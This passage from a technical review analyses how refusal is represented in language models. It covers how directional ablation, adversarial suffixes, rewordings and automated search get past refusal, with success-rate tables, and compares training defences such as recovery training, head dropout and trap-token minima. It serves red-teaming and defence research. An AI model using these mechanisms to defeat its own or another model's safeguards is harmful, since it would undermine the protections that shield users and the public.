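Yeo and colleagues found that harm features drive refusal features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability that the model opened with "I", as its refusals do, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. A search could therefore succeed by making the harm harder for the model to recognise, without acting directly on the refusal direction.

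The harmfulness direction may partly track alarming words instead of harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms that used the word "murder" figuratively. Llama-3-8B answered it, although a monitor reading the end of the instruction flagged it as harmful. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the monitor flagged it only at the later position, where its output in effect repeated the model's refusal.

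### How far to trust an estimated direction

Estimates of a refusal direction change little when the prompts come from similar sources. *RAS* (2026) compared directions from five sets of prompts in a Llama model and found an average similarity of 0.94. Joad and colleagues got 0.96 to 0.99 within each kind of refusal, using only 32 prompts of each type. But the average fell to 0.70 when they compared directions from their large training pool with one from a separately labelled data set. Resampling one source can therefore show that the estimate has little random error, but it can't show that another source would give the same direction.

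A stable direction can also be the wrong one for controlling behaviour. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compared directions estimated from a layer's new output with directions estimated from the residual stream. Steering with the new-output directions controlled refusals, while steering with the residual-stream directions produced degenerate text. The researchers detected no difference when they changed where they applied a direction.

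*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap on a different task, telling real things from invented ones. Two directions each separated the cases almost perfectly, but the similarity between them was only 0.11. Neither was close to the direction that changed the model's behaviour. Many directions can carry the same information, so finding another one that detects harm is weak evidence about how many directions control refusal.

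Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering for various other behaviours changed refusal in three models. How close a direction was to the refusal direction had almost no correlation with how much it changed refusal (between −0.10 and −0.02). Only interventions can therefore show whether two refusal directions with a similarity of 0.5 have the same effect.

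A single direction also captures more of the structure in some models than in others. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) isolated how training changed activations on harmful requests beyond its effect on harmless ones. The main axis of that change had a similarity of 0.86 to the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B and 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### When one direction is not enough

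Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably by adding or ablating them. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one was enough for ordinary refusals of harmful requests, and directions from different estimation methods worked about equally well. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions didn't give reliable control, and ablating the safety direction had little effect. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 still refused many requests after ablation when its default system prompt was in place.

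Some newer models seem to need more than one direction even for harmful requests. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated one, three and five directions found with a classifier that can learn curved boundaries. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after these ablations and after ablating the difference in means.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
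|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger attributes the pattern to model size, but that can't be the whole reason. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 models also reason at length before answering, which gives them more chances to detect the harm. That can't be the whole reason either, because the smaller Qwen3 models do the same and still stopped refusing.

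The extra directions only partly behaved like refusal directions. Ablating them without the first was much less effective, and adding the third, fourth or fifth to harmless requests produced almost no refusals. Winninger chose layers by how well a classifier separated harmful from harmless requests, which may not identify the layers that best control refusal. Better directions might remove more refusals from the 14B model, so the table can't show how many directions its refusal uses.

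### Three different counts

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three quantities: how many directions represent refusal, how many an experimenter must ablate to switch it off, and how many signals must change for it to switch off.

Suppose a model has three refusal signals along directions at right angles, each equal to 1 for a typical harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. An "any-signal" model refuses if at least one signal is above 0.5. An "all-signals" model refuses only if the signals add up to more than 2.5. Three directions represent refusal in both models, but ablating the single diagonal direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ takes $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,0,0)$ and switches refusal off in both. The models differ when only one of the three signals is removed, because the all-signals model then complies and the any-signal model still refuses until the other two also fall to 0.5 or below.

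With the odds used earlier for three signals, a search's rewordings would get past the all-signals model about 30,000 times as often as they would get past the any-signal model. But we can't tell the two models apart by ablating the diagonal direction. Ablation can also fail to stop the any-signal model from refusing an unusual request. For example, it moves a request with signals $(1,0,0)$ to about $(0.67,-0.33,-0.33)$, which the model still refuses.

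Several directions represent refusal, especially if the count includes different kinds of refusal or the recognition of harm. But a single direction is enough to switch off most refusals of harmful requests in many open models, though apparently not in the larger Qwen3 models. Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues can therefore both be right about the models both groups studied.

It is still unclear how many signals have to change to stop refusal. In the models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, ablating any one of several directions could stop refusal, which looks more like the case where refusal needs all the signals. If so, extra directions give a search more ways to succeed. Qwen3-8B looks more like the case where any one signal is enough for refusal, because removing the first direction alone left most refusals in place. It could instead have one strong signal and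 several weak ones that add up to a single decision.

An experiment that both removes and restores directions could decide between these cases. Researchers would estimate five directions on one set of harmful requests, then ablate each of the 31 possible combinations on another set. They would also ablate all five and restore one at a time. Restoring any one direction would bring refusal back in an any-signal model but not in an all-signals model. Random directions would serve as a control, and people would need to check a sample of the answers. The test should include large models with and without reasoning, and should also weaken the signals by the smaller amounts that real rewordings produce. If restoring a single direction brought refusal back, a search would have to suppress all five together, and having few directions would explain its success only if one change of wording tended to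 weaken them all.

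## What a search over prompts changes inside the model

Ablating a few directions in the model's activations switches refusal off. This helps to explain the success of search only if successful prompts also disturb those directions, so the explanation depends on where changes in wording tend to move the activations.

### What chance alone would do

The following calculation is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Take a random step of length 1 in a space with $d$ dimensions. On average, each dimension gets an equal share of the squared length, so a given set of $k$ perpendicular directions gets $k/d$ of it. The part of the step that lies along those directions therefore has a typical length of

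$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With $d=4{,}096$, about 1.6% of a random step's length lies along a single refusal direction, and about 3.5% lies within the span of five. Reaching 50% would take 1,024 directions. So if changes of wording acted like random steps, having few refusal directions would protect a model.

A search with feedback is easier when refusal depends on few directions, because the search may then have only one quantity to lower. Suppose that refusal stops once the component along one direction has fallen by 5, and that each change of wording is a random step of length 1. A step typically changes the component by 1/64, up or down. If the search keeps every step, it takes about 100,000 steps for a typical drift of 5, and half the time the component rises instead of falling. A search that keeps only the steps that lower the component lowers it by 5 in about 800 tries.

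If five perpendicular signals each had to fall by 5, and the score showed their total, the search would need about 1,800 tries. The number of tries grows only with the square root of the number of signals, so feedback matters far more than how many signals there are, at least when the score tracks them this closely.

### Why a new wording is not a random step

The model computes its refusal signal from the words of the request, so rewording the request can move the activations in ways that are far from random, as successful jailbreaks show.

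*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak, ranging from personas and style rules to meaningless suffixes, on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, it averaged the difference in activations between the disguised and plain versions of the same requests. The resulting "jailbreak vectors" mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, whereas two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

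It's tempting to conclude that the jailbreaks share a mechanism, but they may share only a starting point. Let $b$ be what the plain requests have in common, and let $x$ and $y$ be what two types of jailbreak put in its place. If the three vectors are at right angles and equally long, then

$$\cos(x-b,\;y-b)=\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{2\lVert b\rVert^2}=\frac12.$$

Two jailbreaks could have a similarity of 0.5 just because each replaces $b$, the representation of a plain harmful request, with something unrelated. A random step would leave $b$ in place.

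The steering results also fit this reading. The researchers took successful jailbreaks and subtracted the vector of one jailbreak type from the activations of the others. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector, and usually to below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. But subtracting $x-b$ also adds $b$, which pushes the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses.

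Most of the effective jailbreaks also reduced the model's representation of harm at the end of the request, though the effect was much weaker in MPT 7B. Other studies measure refusal at that same position, so harm and refusal are hard to separate here. Larger reductions did not predict higher success rates. On Qwen1.5 14B, one persona succeeded on 97% of requests although it reduced the representation of harm less than other jailbreaks did. Mixing the request with harmless writing tasks was among the jailbreaks that reduced it most, but succeeded on only 30%.

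### How far suffixes push activations away from refusal

Suffixes are convenient to study because researchers can compare the same request with and without one. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used gradient-guided search to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A judge model labeled which combinations worked, and its labels matched human judgments on 98.65% of a sample.

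Let $a$ be the activation for a plain request, $a_s$ the activation with the suffix added, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The researchers measured the component of the plain request, $\hat r^{\top}a$, and two effects of the suffix:

$$\text{push}=\hat r^{\top}(a-a_s),\qquad \text{orthogonal shift}=\big\lVert (a_s-a)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}(a_s-a)\big\rVert.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a harmful request at $(5,5)$ has a component of 7 along $\hat r$. If a suffix moves it to $(4,2)$, the component falls to 4. The push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

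A logistic regression estimated how the three quantities together predict success, while allowing some requests to be easier than others and some suffixes to be stronger. The table converts each quantity's coefficient into the factor by which the odds of success change when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Model | Component of the plain request | Push | Orthogonal shift |
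|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.008 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.9 | 1.7 |

On Qwen, a combination with a 1% chance of success would have a chance of about 18% if the suffix pushed one standard deviation further. The orthogonal shift had a much smaller effect, and on two of the models a larger shift made success less likely. When the regression included only the orthogonal shift, the shift seemed far more important, multiplying the odds of success by 4.2 on Qwen and 13 on Llama 2. Most of that apparent effect probably came from the push, because suffixes that push further also tend to cause a larger orthogonal shift.

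Whether a suffix made for one request also worked on another depended little on how similar the two requests were in meaning. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others, which suggests that they act on something more general than the topic.

The small effect of the orthogonal shift is weak evidence that only one direction matters. The shift is a length that combines changes along thousands of directions, regardless of how much each affects refusal, so it could hide changes along a few that affect refusal strongly. Concept cones contain refusal directions at right angles to one another, so a suffix that suppressed a second one would add to the orthogonal shift, not to the push.

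The regression's three quantities and their products accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in log-odds on three models, but only 19% on Llama-3.2-1B, where suffixes succeeded least often.

Deliberately changing these quantities had smaller effects. When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues reworded requests, a larger refusal component was associated with a lower success rate, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2. Rewarding the search for a larger push raised the success rate on Llama-3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. Rewarding it for a larger orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, in a test with a twentieth as many combinations. Both kinds of movement may therefore contribute, but picking the best of several settings after seeing the results exaggerates the gains.

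*TERM* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts activations and was designed without using the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment still moved prompts with adversarial suffixes back towards refusal and harmless prompts away from it, which indirectly supports the role of the refusal direction.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

With the one suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, the push came with a shift of attention from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used gradient-guided search to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They made each suffix for a single request, but most worked on over 2% of the others, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call a suffix more universal if it works on more requests.

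When the researchers stopped the markers that open the model's turn from attending to the suffix, almost every jailbreak that had worked now failed. Blocking other paths from the suffix had much less effect. Even when the researchers wrote the agreeable opening of the model's reply themselves, blocking the same path still stopped over 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes, so the suffix did more than produce that opening.

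A reverse test used 300 pairs of failed and successful prompts for the same requests. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one made the failed prompt work in most cases. Most of the suffix's effect is therefore carried by a few positions just before the response, which fits the evidence that refusal training acts mainly on the opening of the response.

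To measure how strongly a suffix controls those positions, the researchers split the attention output at the last marker, $Y$, into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. If the suffix contributes $Y_s$, its dominance is

$$\frac{\langle Y_s,\,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The dominances of all the parts add up to 1. For example, if $Y=(3,4)$ and the suffix contributes $(3,3)$, the suffix's dominance is $(9+12)/25=0.84$, and those of the other parts total 0.16.

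Suffixes found by the search had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. In some layers, the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality reached 0.55 in one later-middle layer. The correlation persisted among attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not simply a by-product of success.

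Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the effect by scaling down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers. On a set of prompts chosen to succeed 60% of the time, the attack's success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by one point or less.

These results suggest that a suffix could produce a push by reducing how much information about the request reaches the markers, which would leave the model less from which to compute a refusal signal. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution, but did not establish how it relates to the refusal direction. Their account may also not apply to best-of-N sampling. Misspelling a request adds no separate text that could draw attention away from it, so random changes more likely work by making the request harder to recognise.

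### Jailbreaks that leave the refusal signal on

Other successful prompts seem to get past refusal without lowering its usual signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* measured how three types of jailbreak changed the harmfulness and refusal signals before the model began to answer:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | stays on | suppressed |
| Rewriting by another model | suppressed | stays on |
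| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |

The persona result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks lower refusal signals without greatly changing the model's judgement of harm. The rewriting result is harder to explain if a single signal decides whether the model refuses, because the model complied while the refusal signal was active. During the answer, both signals were strong again for personas and rewritten requests, but apparently too late to stop the model from answering.

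However, the measurements come from a late layer, chosen because the two directions differ most there. The directions nearly coincide in the middle layers, where directional ablation usually works best. A rewrite that lowers "harmfulness" late in the model might therefore have lowered the combined signal in the middle layers.

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) studied individual features instead of whole directions. They used transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of many features. In five small and mid-sized models, they looked for features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Ablating a single feature could turn up to 82.5% of refusals into harmful answers.

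They then had another model rewrite refused requests until the rewrites succeeded, and compared the features before and after. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active, by 18% to 60%, and four became more active. One feature's activity in Qwen3-1.7B fell by 80%. In nearly every case where a feature's activity fell, the features that inhibit it had become stronger, so the new wording was suppressing it.

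Swain and Dutta tested whether this inhibition matters by making the inhibiting features eight times as strong without changing the prompts. The model then answered 29% of the requests it had refused, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features. But in successful jailbreaks, restoring a single feature to its earlier level rarely made the model refuse again.

The "all-signals" model predicts this asymmetry, because restoring one signal doesn't help if others are still missing. The evidence is not decisive, because rewriting a prompt changes much more than these features. In Qwen3-8B, these features were also in the last few layers, close to the choice of words.

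The features had little direct connection with the refusal direction. In Gemma-2-2B, what they added to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with it. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-ranked features pointed away from it. A prompt could therefore switch off features that refusal depends on without directly lowering the component along the refusal direction, which most studies measure, although later layers might still lower it as a result.

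### How well the score guides a search

Many automated searches score a prompt by how likely the model is to begin with a fixed agreeable phrase $y$ of $n$ tokens, and try to minimise

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_{<t}).$$

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) found that some prompts with good scores failed because the model's first token was still likely to begin a refusal, while many prompts with worse scores succeeded.

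Suppose the phrase has ten tokens. With one prompt, the first token has a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%, so $L=4.7$. With a second prompt, every token has a probability of 60%, so $L=5.1$. The first prompt has the better score, but the model starts its response with the agreeable token only 1% of the time, compared with 60% for the second. The later probabilities are calculated as if the model had already begun to agree, which it rarely does with the first prompt.

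Looking only at the opening of a response can also mislead, since the same words can begin different answers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes edits to the activations of Qwen2.5-3B that made the start of a stock refusal likely. Some of the responses continued as friendly replies instead, because the refusals and the friendly replies both began with "I'm".

How a score changes from one wording to the next also matters. Neither the safety basin in weight space nor the slope that Biroli found with continuous adjustments shows this.

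*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped part of the landscape with an evolutionary search. The search placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid by how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed. It made 15,000 queries per model and kept the prompt in each cell that drew the most harmful answer, as rated by judge models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells rated above 0.5 | Average rating |
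|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Nearly every cell on Llama's map was unsafe, so a search could succeed with almost any combination of the two qualities. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, safe and unsafe cells were next to each other. On GPT-5-Mini, the search found no cell above the threshold, and a search there would have had little change in score to guide it.

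The maps don't show whether the landscape is smooth from one token to the next, because prompts in neighbouring cells may be worded completely differently. A language model only scored them as similar in two respects. The maps also keep only the worst answer in each cell, which makes a model look more uniformly vulnerable than it would on typical prompts.

The ratings also call for caution. All four methods that Munshi and colleagues ran on GPT-5-Mini peaked at exactly 0.50, which may have more to do with how the judges rated harmless answers than with a natural ceiling. Their comparison of methods on Llama also lists 173 unsafe cells for a search that filled only 45, which is impossible.

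### A defence that plants misleading minima

A developer could defend against search by making the score that guides it misleading. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe such a defence in *TrapSuffix*; it is called Snare in a later version. They fine-tuned three models so that suffixes containing any of 100 planted tokens would look promising to a search without producing harmful answers. These tokens create local minima, where the score is better than anywhere nearby. The training also taught the models to give harmless replies that don't look like refusals, so that some attack programs would stop too early.

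The tests included a genetic search and a random search, each on 100 requests per model. Across the three models, the defence cut the genetic search's success rate from 46% to about 1% and the random search's from 85% to about 5%. This is strong evidence that such searches depend on how the score varies with the prompt.

Those percentages count every harmful answer. The headline result uses a looser rule, which also credits the defence when an attack works but leaves a planted token in the prompt. By this rule, the average attack success rate across five attacks was about 1%. The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently by reading the proportion 0.01 as a percentage. Counting all 124 successful attacks gives a rate of about 8%, and 91 of them came from a single attack designed to transfer between models.

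As intended, gradient-guided searches improved their scores more on the defended models than on the undefended ones, yet succeeded far less often. Premature stopping clearly contributed to the genetic search's results. Between 96% and 100% of the answers it recorded as successes were harmless, so an attacker with a better judge would have kept searching.

Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew all the planted tokens and avoided them. This attacker failed on all 25 requests, even with 4,000 steps of gradient-guided search. But a test of the same size without the defence succeeded on only 4 of 25, so the result is weak evidence of lasting protection. Du and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with random or genetic search. Best-of-N sampling doesn't follow a score, so planted minima can't divert it.

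### Through the refusal direction or round it

Suffixes found by gradient-guided search seem to work mostly through the refusal direction, at least in three of the four models that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, their measurements left most of the variation unexplained. Rewritten requests work in more varied ways. Some weaken the model's recognition of harm or suppress individual features, and the late refusal signal may stay on while the model complies.

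The most relevant evidence on random changes comes from Biroli, who added noise to token vectors and found that movement along his probe's direction accounted for only a small part of the effect. This suggests that random changes work largely by means other than movement along the refusal direction. However, the probe's direction may not be the refusal direction, and the result may not carry over to misspelled text.

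A more direct test would be to run successful prompts from each kind of search while holding the refusal component at the level the plain request produces. If the prompts stopped working, their success would depend on lowering that component; otherwise, they must work in some other way. Adding the refusal direction wouldn't be a fair test, because adding enough of it makes a model refuse harmless requests too.

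Low-dimensional refusal plausibly explains why a search with feedback can take little compute, since progress on one signal may be enough. It doesn't explain best-of-N sampling well, because that method gets no feedback to guide it. Best-of-N sampling needs ordinary changes of wording to disrupt refusal often. They can do so by interfering with how the model reads the request, however many directions refusal uses afterwards.

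## Which training changes make search harder

Each explanation of why crude search works implies a remedy. If refusal acts mainly on the opening of a response, a model that can still stop partway through should be harder to search against. If refusal depends on too few parts of the model, spreading it over more of them should help. If it fails the way other learned boundaries do, training on the prompts that attacks find should fix it near those prompts, and perhaps nowhere else. If refusal is never certain, lowering the chance of success per try should proportionally raise the number of tries needed. Researchers have tried versions of all four remedies, but often without testing them against search.

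### Recovering from a harmful opening

To deepen refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues trained it on harmful answers that break off into a refusal. For a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, the model reads the first $k$ tokens of $h$ and must continue with $r$. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

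where $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is the original model's own response to it. In half of the harmful examples $k=0$, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. There were only 256 harmful requests, and $\alpha$ was 0.2.

The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. For sampling and suffixes, the researchers used both their own set of requests and the set from the paper that introduced the attack.

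| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling with varied settings, own requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling with varied settings, original requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Gradient-guided suffix search, own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Gradient-guided suffix search, original requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

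Success with supplied openings nearly vanished, as expected, since those openings closely resemble the training examples. Sampling is the closest of these tests to crude search, and its result supports the shallow view, because a lucky opening no longer led so reliably to a harmful answer. Suffix search held up better, keeping between 29% and 50% of its earlier success. A suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole answer, so it can also weaken refusal at later tokens. Similarly, when Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeable opening themselves, the jailbreaks still depended on the suffix. The training made the model only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

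Since half of the harmful examples were plain refusals, extra refusal training could account for some of the gain. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained four models on the same data with and without the harmful openings. On Llama-3-8B, supplied openings succeeded 82.7% of the time after plain refusal training and 3.0% after recovery training, so that difference clearly came from the recovery examples. Gradient-guided search succeeded 62% of the time after plain refusal training and 50% after recovery training, compared with 24% on the original model, so both kinds of training made Llama 3 easier to attack with suffixes. On Gemma-7B, the same search succeeded 40% of the time after plain refusal training and 2% after recovery training. Recovery training seems to protect reliably against supplied openings, but how much it hinders search depends heavily on the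 model.

### Putting the training examples in order

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) made refusal deeper by changing only the reference model that DPO compares against and the order of the preference pairs. They did not write any artificial recoveries.

For each request, the model first wrote a response before any safety training. The researchers turned this response, and the safe and unsafe responses from the preference pair, into vectors $\hat e$, $e^+$ and $e^-$ that represent their meaning. The score of the pair is

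$$m=\cos(\hat e,\,e^+)-\cos(\hat e,\,e^-).$$

A high score means the model already responds more like the safe response, so the pair is easy. Training runs through three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within a stage, about $\sqrt{t/T}$ of the pairs are in use after a fraction $t/T$ of the steps, so half are in use after a quarter of the stage.

After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. DPO's training signal shrinks as the model's preference for the safe response grows beyond the reference model's. The signal is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two preferences in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, as in these experiments, this factor falls to 0.018 when $\Delta$ reaches 40. Updating the reference model resets $\Delta$ to zero and the factor to 0.5, so training can strengthen the preference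 further.

To see how deep the effect went, Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. The total reduction was about three times as large as after ordinary DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 after ordinary DPO. This means a typical unsafe token in that range became about 8,000 times less likely, compared with 27 times after ordinary DPO. These figures describe particular unsafe wordings, though, and a model that avoids one wording can still write another.

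This training reduced the success rate of a random search on Yi-1.5-9B from 38.3% to 5.8%. The search tried about 1,300 candidates for each of 40 requests, and the researchers call its success rates a lower bound on what a larger budget would achieve. Across five attacks and three models, average success fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed below 2%, and MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

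It is hard to tell how much of this is due to depth, because the models also became better at refusing plain harmful requests. On three sets of such requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. All three models began as versions whose refusal someone had already removed, and ordinary DPO rebuilt it so poorly that Qwen3-8B still answered 46% of one set of plain harmful requests. A better-trained starting point would have left less room for improvement.

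The curriculum doesn't seem to help especially where training examples are scarce. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for kinds of harm that made up less than 5% of the training data, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for better-covered kinds. Kumar and colleagues stress that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare kinds, but both rates fell by a factor of about four.

Poor data may be a simpler cause of weak refusal. In one popular public set of preference pairs, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the labels recorded only which response was safer. In another, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Kumar and colleagues kept 12% of the pairs from the two sets and trained every method on the cleaned data, so their experiments don't show how much the cleaning helped.

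### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for concentration in the model's components instead of its output. If head $h$ adds $O_h$ to the residual stream and $r$ is the refusal direction, they score the head by

$$\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

and then switch off the heads with the highest scores. Switching off even a moderate number sharply raised the rate of harmful answers. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads off. Jailbreaks also lowered the combined score of the eight most important heads, although different attacks bypassed different ones.

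Their remedy is dropout, a standard way to stop a network from relying on particular parts. During fine-tuning, the program switches off each head with 50% probability on harmful requests, but not on harmless ones, and doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average unchanged. If refusal relied on ten particular heads, all ten would be on only about once in 1,000 steps. The training targets are the model's own earlier responses to 256 harmful requests, so the model learns to give the same refusals with about half of its heads switched off.

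Search was the main test. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after training, along with over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Basic evolutionary search | Hierarchical evolutionary search | Random search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
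| Qwen-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

These are the largest reductions in the success of crude search from any training change discussed here, and over-refusal hardly changed. But the experiments don't rule out explanations other than spread. Huang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, not with copies fine-tuned on the same data without dropout. They also ran the published attack code without adapting it to the defence. Peng and colleagues found that random changes to the weights were often enough to stop a published jailbreak, so some of the reduction may come simply from changing the weights.

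The evolutionary searches also stopped once a response lacked stock refusal phrases, and a stricter judge checked the response only afterward. If the trained models gave harmless responses without those phrases, the searches would have stopped too early, as they did against Snare's planted tokens. A control without dropout and a search with a better stopping rule would settle most of these doubts with little extra work.

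### Removing the refusal direction during training

If refusal is weak because it depends on one direction, a model that learns to refuse without that direction should be harder to attack. Xie and colleagues built this idea into their training, which they call DeepRefusal. They estimate the refusal direction $\hat r$ once, before training starts. Then, while the model learns to refuse harmful requests and to recover from harmful openings, they ablate the direction at random:

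$$x'=x-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

Here $Q_l$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each layer $l$ and 0 otherwise, and $M_{l,t}$ is set the same way for each token $t$ in that layer. With $p=0.5$, ablation affects about a quarter of the activations. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for different values of $p$. The middle columns give attack success rates, including those for requests disguised as code and for ablating the trained model's own refusal direction.

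| $p$ | Gradient-guided search | Request disguised as code | Ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p=0.3$, the search succeeded less than half as often as at $p=0$, but ablation worked almost as well. So the model became harder to search against before it stopped depending on its refusal direction.

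Two variants of the training separate these effects more clearly. In one, Xie and colleagues kept the random ablation but left out the harmful openings. Ablation never succeeded against this model, but the search still succeeded 50% of the time. In the other, they kept the openings and recomputed the direction throughout training. Ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time, and the search only 14%. The model that no longer depended on its refusal direction was easier to search against than the one that still did, which counts against the idea that dependence on one direction makes search easy. However, the evidence comes from single training runs on one model, with at most 100 requests per search. The search also used gradients, so random and evolutionary search could give different results.

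The method also worked less evenly on other models. Mistral-7B still answered 73.5% of the requests disguised as code after training with $p=0.5$.

### Imitation, reasoning and preferences compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues also tested their models on 2,000 adversarial prompts and on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on the adversarial prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on the harmless ones.

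| Model | Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

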